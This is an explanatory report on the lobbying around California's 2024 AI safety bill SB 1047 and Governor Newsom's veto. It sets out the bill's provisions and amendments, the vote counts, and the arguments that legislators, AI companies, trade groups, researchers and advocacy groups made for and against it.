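# The lobbying of Governor Newsom over California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024

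## What was Newsom deciding, and when did the lobbying start?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. In the weeks before the veto, members of Congress, AI companies and their employees, trade associations, scientists and film actors tried to influence the outcome. Some wrote to Newsom, some wrote to Wiener or the Speaker of the state Assembly and sent Newsom a copy, and others made public statements.

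The bill had three sponsors, which in California means outside organisations that formally back a bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office listed them in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### What the bill would have required

The bill placed duties on anyone who trained a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the thresholds for computing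 operations, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that, according to Wiener's office, covered models would be substantially more powerful than any AI that existed in August 2024.

Developers had to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also meant casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

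Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Most of the scheme depended on the protocol, which had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The developer could choose the methods, but the protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had done what it promised. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous information redacted. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

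Under the shutdown duty, which opponents called a "kill switch", a "full shutdown" meant stopping only the training and any copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. If a company had released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download, the definition did not cover the copies on other people's computers.

The bill also required the developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 1 January 2026, it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

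Employees could report their company to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that it was breaking these rules, or that one of its models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company could not stop them or retaliate. These protections also applied to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and to warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

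The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty applied to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This threshold was much lower than critical harm, since one injury could be enough if it came from a breach of the bill's duties. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

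### The amendments of mid-August

Much of the early criticism concerned a harsher version of the bill, which never reached Newsom. Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes Claude, set out the objections in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. That version let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong, which Anthropic called pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic argued that the science of preventing AI catastrophes was too young for the state to prescribe methods, and asked for a law that punished companies mainly when a catastrophe had occurred.

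Wiener accepted a good part of this. On 15 August the committee approved the bill with his amendments, which Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, itemised for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Four of them matter most for the lobbying that followed:

- The Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, disappeared. Its main tasks (updating the computing threshold, issuing guidance and writing rules for auditors) went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.
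- The penalty of perjury went too. Developers would still have to declare their compliance, but in an ordinary statement to the attorney general.
- "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care". The old phrase concerned the result, since a developer's testing had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The new one concerned conduct: had the developer taken the care that a reasonable person would have taken? Courts already apply that standard in ordinary negligence cases.
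- Civil penalties against developers now required actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports instead of only filing them with the regulator, and the rules for auditors became binding.

Pre-harm enforcement also survived in part. Under the final text, the attorney general could still seek a penalty over an imminent threat, and could ask a court for an injunction, an order to act or to stop acting, over any violation. Some of the reporting got this wrong, including KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, which said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Calvin replied that the bar for an injunction was high, because California courts grant one only against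 wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. In its second letter, of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) agreed that the power was much narrower than before but still thought it open to overreach.

Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Wiener had dropped the new regulator, the perjury clause and a section on uniform pricing for computing. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model.

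### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32–1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, by 48–16, so the Senate had to vote again. It approved the changes on 29 August, by 30–9. These figures come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which reproduces the official bill history. The two August dates match the final text of the bill.

The official counts are the ones to use, but other counts were also published. On the night of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 for Bloomberg, KQED reported 41–16, and Wiener's office announced 49–15. His office later gave the final Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Assembly members may add or change votes after the roll call as long as the outcome stays the same, which probably explains most of the differences among the Assembly counts.

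### The governor's choices, and why opponents turned to him

Newsom could sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature by doing nothing. He could not amend it or strike out parts of it. The legislature presented the bill to him at 3 p.m. on 9 September, and he had until 30 September to act.

The legislature did not override Newsom's veto. An override requires two thirds of the members of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, which would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. Several Assembly members who had opposed the bill or not voted would have had to side with Wiener against a governor of their own party.

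The opponents were losing by wide margins in the legislature, but a veto would still block the bill, which largely explains their strategy. The bill cleared its three Assembly committees by 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. Opposition grew over the summer, with the noes in the Senate rising from one to nine, but it never came near a majority.

Newsom may also have been open to persuasion. In mid-August, observers expected the bill to pass and he had not taken a side, though he had earlier expressed concern about over-regulation, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. He generally does not comment on pending bills, so neither camp could infer much from his silence. Wiener told KQED that he had made the August changes in large part to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and with Newsom.

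Supporters of the bill wrote to Newsom before its opponents did. On 7 August Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) sent *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. On the same day Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House, sent her objections to Wiener, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She and seven colleagues then asked Newsom for a veto in the House letter of 15 August, two weeks before the bill passed.

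The eight members wrote their letter before the committee adopted the amendments that same day, so it addressed a text that was about to change. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged this on 19 August in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas. They welcomed several of the changes but still opposed the bill. Anyone who cites the House letter as a verdict on the bill that Newsom vetoed should also cite this second letter.

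### Before passage: 7 to 29 August

- 7 August: Lofgren to Wiener. She urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.
- 7 August: Bengio and colleagues to Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and Speaker Rivas. They asked for support.
- 11 August: Wiener to Lofgren. He disputed several of her claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).
- 13 August: Representative Ro Khanna, in a public statement that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited. He voiced concern that the bill would punish developers and stifle innovation.
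- 15 August: eight California Democrats in the US House to Newsom. They asked for a veto, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) recounts.
- 16 August: Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, in a public statement. Pelosi (2024), in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, declared her opposition.
- 19 August: Lofgren and Eshoo to Rivas, with a copy to Newsom. They asked the legislature not to approve the bill.
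- 21 August: OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, to Wiener, with a copy to Newsom. The company opposed the bill but did not ask Newsom for a veto.
- 21 August: Anthropic to Newsom. The company judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs and stopped short of asking him to sign.
- 22 August: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to Newsom. It asked for a veto if the bill passed.
- 26 August: Elon Musk, in a public post on X. He wrote that California should "probably pass" the bill, as KQED reported.
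- 27 August: a coalition of technology and policy groups to Newsom. They asked for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), which one signatory publicised the next day in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).
- 28 August: the Assembly passed the bill.
- 29 August: Pelosi, on KQED radio. She repeated her opposition on the day of the final Senate vote.

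### After passage: 30 August to 29 September

- 30 August: two national trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, to Newsom. They asked for a veto in SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024).
- 6 September: the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allied groups to Newsom. They asked for a veto.
- 9 September: around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a statement. They supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).
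- 16 September: signatories of an *Open Letter* to Newsom. They asked for a veto, and the organisers were still collecting names on this date.
- 17 September: ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' advocacy group, to Newsom. It wrote in support of the bill.
- 17 September: Newsom himself, at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. He spoke of a possible "chilling effect" on AI development, as Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported.
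- 24 September: Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and other artists to Newsom. They asked him to sign, in a letter covered by the Los Angeles Times (2024).
- 29 September: Newsom to the California State Senate. He returned the bill unsigned, with a veto message from the Office of the Governor of California (2024).

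## Who asked Newsom to veto the bill, and on what grounds?

Eight House Democrats made the first known request for a veto on 15 August. Zoe Lofgren had made most of their arguments eight days earlier in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. Her main objection was that developers did not yet have standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm, so the bill would make companies liable under guidance that nobody had written. She also thought the bill focused on the wrong dangers, writing that there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties and plenty of evidence of AI-driven discrimination and misinformation.

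Lofgren also worried about the bill's effect on open source. Companies such as Meta publish some of their models for anyone to download and modify, and smaller firms build on them because they cannot afford to train their own. Lofgren argued that developers would stop publishing models if they might be liable for a stranger's misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its maker could switch off. She cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. She did like the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers.

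The seven colleagues who joined her in the House letter were, according to Roll Call, Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They told Newsom that the bill would put California's economy at risk "with very little public safety benefit". They also argued that a developer could not vouch for what people did with a model without intruding on their privacy rights. As an alternative, they proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

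### What Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed after the amendments

The House letter predated the August amendments, so the 19 August letter to Speaker Rivas better shows the congressional case against the amended bill, though only Lofgren and Eshoo signed it. They attached a staff memo on the amendments and called the new public reporting requirements a positive change, but they still thought the science was too immature for such a restrictive law. They also doubted that one state could keep dangerous models away from anyone, because a developer elsewhere could publish a modified model and Californians could download it.

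They also objected to the bill's narrow scope, because if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect their position. Many other opponents complained instead that the bill would cover small firms.

Finally, they argued that Congress should handle the issue. They wrote that both had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal override, but that the national interest here was large enough that the state should defer.

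Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the House letter the following week. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote for the group that the bill did not require anyone to follow federal testing guidance, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published some in July, and that the leading companies had promised the White House to do this kind of testing. Gandhi also wrote that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model took over responsibility for it. Congress, Gandhi added, could override the state at any time by passing its own law.

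Gandhi was right about the shutdown duty, since the bill's definition left out copies on other people's computers. The objection about liability had more merit. Someone who spent less than $10 million modifying an open model did not become its developer, so the company that had published the model still had to consider what such modifications might do. But the company owed only reasonable care, and it would not have faced a penalty merely because a stranger had used its model to do harm.

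The lack of a federal bill weakened the case for leaving the issue to Congress. Lofgren praised the veto the day it was issued and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). KQED reported that her committee had recently advanced nine bills, but no committee had passed anything on the scale of SB 1047.

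### Pelosi's statement, and the dispute over her motive

Nancy Pelosi did not sign the House letter, but she issued a press statement on 16 August calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and more harmful than helpful. According to The Voice of San Francisco, she referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that the bill would stifle innovation. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes her as wanting small entrepreneurs and academia, not Big Tech, to dominate AI. Wiener answered that all the large AI companies had already promised to perform the safety tests the bill required.

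There is no record of a letter from Pelosi to Newsom, and her statement did not ask him for a veto. Gandhi's reply distinguishes Pelosi's press statement from the House letter, and the list of congressional letters that Lofgren's committee published after the veto includes none from her. OpenAI probably caused some of the confusion by naming Pelosi together with the House members and then writing that "they" had encouraged Newsom to veto the bill.

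Politico reported at the time that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's House seat and might one day run against her daughter Christine for it, and Fortune (2024) repeated the report. This led to the theory that Pelosi wanted to deny a rival a victory. She rejected the theory on KQED's *Forum* on 29 August, saying that Politico's reporters did not know what they were talking about and that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". After the veto, Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, cited unnamed insiders who spoke of a "shadow campaign" by Pelosi against Wiener, but it offered no evidence that this explained her statement against the bill.

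Christine Pelosi never entered the race. In November 2025 she announced that she would run for Wiener's state Senate seat instead, SFist (2025) reported. In November 2026 San Francisco's voters elected Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi, who had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Her endorsement of Chan is consistent with the theory, but it came long after the bill and is weak evidence of why she opposed it. She also had a simpler reason to oppose it, since she represented a city full of AI companies and several colleagues who worked on technology had already opposed it.

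London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco and a local ally of Wiener, also opposed the bill. She wrote in an open letter that government and industry needed to work together more before the state legislated.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI sent its letter of 21 August to Wiener and copied Newsom. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. He said the people who understood them worked for federal bodies such as the National Security Council and NIST, and that expertise would be spread too thinly if states competed for the same few specialists. He also thought a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. He was willing to leave some subjects to the states, including deepfakes and bias in hiring.

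He listed several federal measures that OpenAI supported. One would have given the new US AI Safety Institute Congress's backing, and others would have paid for AI education and widened access to computing for research. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it.

Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He gave no figures or examples but quoted Lofgren's remark that companies might incorporate elsewhere.

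Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI did not "criticise a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said it had not done so and he doubted it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law.

Wiener was nearly right about the letter. Kwon mentioned the safety and security protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and did not argue that any of them would work badly. Wiener overstated OpenAI's position, though, when he said it had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that the company supported the intent behind some provisions.

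In his response, Wiener also called the idea that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based. This is a good answer to the threat of moving a head office, but a less complete answer to Kwon, who was talking about people leaving. Still, a company that cannot escape the law by moving has less reason to take its engineers elsewhere.

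### The trade associations

Four groups of business and policy organisations wrote to Newsom between 22 August and 6 September, and all of them asked for a veto.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote first, while the bill was still before the legislature. It called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. It was especially concerned about small businesses, fearing that many would lose the open models that let them compete with larger companies. According to its own research, nearly a third of small businesses in California already used AI.

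Eight groups, including the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress and the internet trade association NetChoice (2024), signed the coalition letter that the R Street Institute dated 27 August. They had read the amended bill and accepted that Wiener had made the changes in good faith, but they still objected to its whole approach. They argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate the development of models. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, made much the same argument to KQED. But, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a terrorist group adapting a published model is unlikely to comply with California's rules.

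The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. It cited a study that concluded that language models like ChatGPT could not acquire new skills on their own and so posed no existential threat. But the study covered existing models, so it could not settle what the more powerful models the bill was meant to cover could do.

The coalition also complained that whether a model was covered depended partly on the average market price of cloud computing. Large customers negotiate discounts and private terms, so a developer might struggle to tell which side of the $100 million threshold a model was on. This was a real drafting problem, though it would have affected only models close to the threshold.

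In a joint letter on 30 August, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill would make AI less safe. They wrote that it would restrict the development of safety tools and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and would push users towards less safe foreign models. They gave no example of a safety tool that the bill would have blocked. They also said developers would have to foresee every possible misuse, which is more than reasonable care demands.

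The California Chamber of Commerce sent the last of these letters on 6 September, with 13 other organisations including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association. The chamber compared an AI developer under the bill to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and who is automatically liable if somebody does. The final bill did not require such a guarantee or impose automatic liability. The chamber also said that "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign could qualify only if it caused damage on the scale of the bill's other critical harms.

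The chamber's better argument was against using computing power and cost to decide which models were dangerous, since a cheaper, more efficient model could cause the same harm and fall entirely outside the bill. The chamber also tailored its appeal to Newsom, quoting his own warning at a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year about what might happen "if we over-regulate". It suggested that he issue an executive order or support a different bill the following year.

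These opponents relied heavily on one another, so Newsom received many more letters than independent assessments of the bill. The U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna, the coalition quoted the House letter, SIIA linked to it, and the California Chamber ended with Pelosi's opinion of the bill. OpenAI cited both Lofgren and Pelosi, and Pelosi cited Li.

### Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the claim about jail

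The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up incubator Y Combinator ran the most public campaign against the bill. In June, Y Combinator published a letter signed by more than 100 start-ups, arguing that responsibility for misuse should rest with those who abuse AI tools, not those who build them. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, hosted Wiener for a debate in late July and said afterwards that he had not changed his mind, according to Government Technology.

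Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments. The firm said it had investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI. It raised a constitutional objection that few others did. A state may not burden interstate trade more than the local benefits justify, and the firm considered the benefits of SB 1047 essentially nil. It also argued that creating weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes.

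Most of a16z's letter concerned start-ups. The firm argued that the $100 million threshold offered them little protection, because several had raised more than that to train models. But the bill measured the computing cost of a single model, not the money a company had raised. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning, and the models it named were not fine-tuned versions of a covered model.

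The firm then compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. This comparison leaves out the bill's $100 million threshold. As computing becomes cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that and fall outside the bill's scope. The firm's objection about small modifications was stronger, because the version it was reading set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, though the August amendments added one of $10 million.

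*Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, quotes a letter from start-up founders, organised by Y Combinator, which said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false".

The claim drew on the bill's earlier text, but that text does not support it. Before the August amendments, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury what critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and how far its safety protocol might fall short of preventing them. Perjury is a crime, but a16z conceded to Wiener that under California law it must be wilful and the person must know the facts in question. An executive who knew of a danger and swore that there was none might therefore have committed perjury, but not one who honestly failed to foresee a misuse.

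The firm made a more careful version of the argument. It wrote that executives would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks and might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates useless. This was a reasonable criticism of the clause. Wiener removed the clause two weeks later, so the claim about jail, which had little basis before, had none by the time the bill reached Newsom.

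Lovely disputes other statements by a16z, including the claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used hazardously. The bill's text at the time required reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Lovely also notes that a16z had invested in Fei-Fei Li's company, which Li did not mention when she wrote against the bill in Fortune. In December, after the veto, Martin Casado, the a16z partner who spoke most forcefully against the bill, said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Fortune, 2024).

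### Lobbyists and money

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against the bill in Sacramento, and OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there in the spring of 2024, according to KQED. How much any of them spent on SB 1047 is unknown. Google's third-quarter filing, for instance, covers more than 30 bills and doesn't break down spending by bill.

Google reported spending $10.7 million from July to September, the period in which the legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it, but CalMatters (2024) traced most of this to a fight over whether technology companies should pay news publishers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million from Google and the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million, and both groups ran advertisements against the journalism bills. The $7 million should therefore not be counted as spending against SB 1047, although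 the computer association also signed the California Chamber's letter opposing that bill.

The remaining $950,000 or so covered all of Google's other state lobbying that quarter. Meta reported nearly $366,000 and Amazon more than $918,000, also for lobbying on all subjects. Another figure, nearly $800,000 for Google and Meta combined, covers dozens of policies and only January to June, before any of the letters to Newsom.

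Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work against his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place much more online and on social media than inside the Capitol. On 13 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. None of that money went to Newsom, and the legislators had already voted.

Reports of personal ties to the governor are harder to check. Lovely writes that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, but names neither the adviser nor a firm. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, points to Ron Conway, a technology investor and Newsom donor who gave $200,000 to the campaign against the governor's recall in 2021. It says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill, and does not report what he said to Newsom.

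## Who spoke up for the bill, and on what grounds?

Anthropic narrowly favored the bill after Wiener amended it. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which like Anthropic would have had to comply with it, each wrote letters opposing it.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic sent its first letter, dated 23 July, to Buffy Wicks's committee under the heading "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) would not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if Wiener made all the changes it requested. It left open whether it would support the bill if he made only some of them.

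Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter as the company's lead on state policy, proposed that each developer write and publish its own safety and security protocol, without the state dictating the contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose weak protocol had contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

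Dempsey answered the objection to that last point that no court would blame a laptop manufacturer because a terrorist planned an attack on one of its laptops. He argued that the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse. He also drew on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary protocol, in which the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the protocol to a product launch.

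Some of his other requests had less to do with how immature the science was. He wanted the whistleblower protections to cover only direct employees, and only reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol. Wiener kept the broader protections.

The bill's supporters objected to this letter. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled Californians on Anthropic's proposals in early August. In AIPI's *Poll*, 17 percent agreed that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards beforehand. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, accused Anthropic of trying to water down the bill.

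Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the second letter to Newsom himself on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) listed three main benefits of the amended bill:

- Companies would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it. Several leading developers already had one, but others did not, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.
- The bill would make clear that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its model, and would tie that liability to the quality of its protocol.
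- Companies would have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk, instead of only in making their models more powerful.

Amodei thought the cost of compliance was probably "feasible" for companies like his. He still worried that auditors working under binding state rules would check compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely worded duty of reasonable care. He did not expect this to bring back the earlier version's enforcement before harm occurred, but he found the text ambiguous enough to be concerned. He also still disliked the injunctions, the reporting deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He considered all of this manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

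Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He set out the pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision, without asking him to sign, and offered principles for regulating AI whether or not the bill became law. He disagreed with OpenAI, which had sent its own letter the same day, about leaving national security to the federal government. He accepted that it might in theory be a federal matter, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse could become possible within one to three years.

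Supporters tended to leave out the qualifications in Anthropic's letter about the bill. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, wrote in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance". Astral Codex Ten went further and said the company had come out in support. Garrison Lovely's article in The American Prospect more accurately described the letter as "just short of endorsing" the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, used the letter to criticize their old employer, arguing that Anthropic had raised specific objections, asked for changes and then judged the result, while OpenAI had simply opposed the bill.

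The opponents' coalition wrote to Newsom six days after Amodei and drew the opposite conclusion from the same amendments. It complained that CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, had been cut to a feasibility study, as the R Street Institute records, and that the bill therefore now did nothing for California's lead in AI.

### Four professors and Elon Musk

Two weeks earlier, on 7 August, four professors had sent Newsom a much less guarded opinion. They were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. The four called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They wrote that developers would need no licence or permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be automatically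 liable for a catastrophe. They also called the bill "light-touch", which fits the final version even better, because amendments later in August made it less strict.

They devoted much of their letter to answering the investors who had dismissed the risks as science fiction. They argued that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This argument works for liability, because a company pays damages only if harm occurs, but it is weaker for audits and annual reports, which cost money whether or not the danger is real.

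They also wrote that the bill was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. The opponents' coalition later told Newsom that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the EU's AI Act. Both claims could be true, since a law can be less restrictive overall but stricter on particular points.

The professors wrote that California had fewer rules for potentially catastrophic AI than for sandwich shops. They argued against leaving the matter to Washington because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending "Chevron deference", the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

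The professors judged the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, and thought some might emerge within years rather than decades, but they did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. Their letter therefore rested heavily on who had signed it. They could show Newsom that serious researchers feared these dangers, but not that the field agreed, because other eminent researchers opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

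Elon Musk supported the bill in a post on 26 August, addressed to nobody in particular. Digital Trends reported that he called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, and wrote that he had advocated regulating AI for over 20 years. Dan Hendrycks said that he and Musk had discussed the bill a few days before. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, had helped to write the bill, and advised Musk's company xAI on safety. Musk had publicly insulted Wiener in July, and xAI was building a very large computing cluster in Memphis, so the bill could well have applied to his own models.

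Supporters valued Elon Musk's endorsement for political reasons. Astral Codex Ten, which was more excited about it than about any other endorsement, described Musk as the ideal person to rebut the charge that interfering Democrats wanted to crush progress. His support may not have influenced Newsom, who is a Democrat.

### Employees of the AI companies

The statement of 9 September came from people who had built the models, many of them at companies that opposed the bill. Among the roughly 120 signatories, Axios named Hinton, who had worked at Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

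The employees wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. This bears on Lofgren's main objection, that nobody yet had reliable tests. But a company can run useful tests before the field has agreed on standard ones, and Anthropic's difficulties with its own protocol suggest that this was roughly the situation in 2024. The employees were well placed to say that companies could make a reasonable attempt, and the final bill demanded something closer to that than to certainty.

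They were volunteers and a small fraction of the people who worked at those companies. But others shared their doubts about the threat that companies would leave California. Researchers at leading AI firms scoffed at the idea when The American Prospect asked them, and Amodei had called such threats "just theater", according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024).

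### Actors, unions and women's groups

By 11 September three more letters had reached Newsom, and The Verge published them. They came from SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 screen actors and other performers, from the National Organization for Women (NOW), and from Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

Neither SAG-AFTRA nor the two women's groups specialised in catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA called the bill "a measured first step" and described its safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, but the union's own experience of AI consisted of stolen likenesses and fake pornography of its members. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, argued that the dangers experts warned of would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups, and reminded Newsom that women had repeatedly voted for him. Both women's groups compared AI to social media,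 which they thought the government had regulated too late. Nunes repeated the comparison after the veto in a statement titled *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*.

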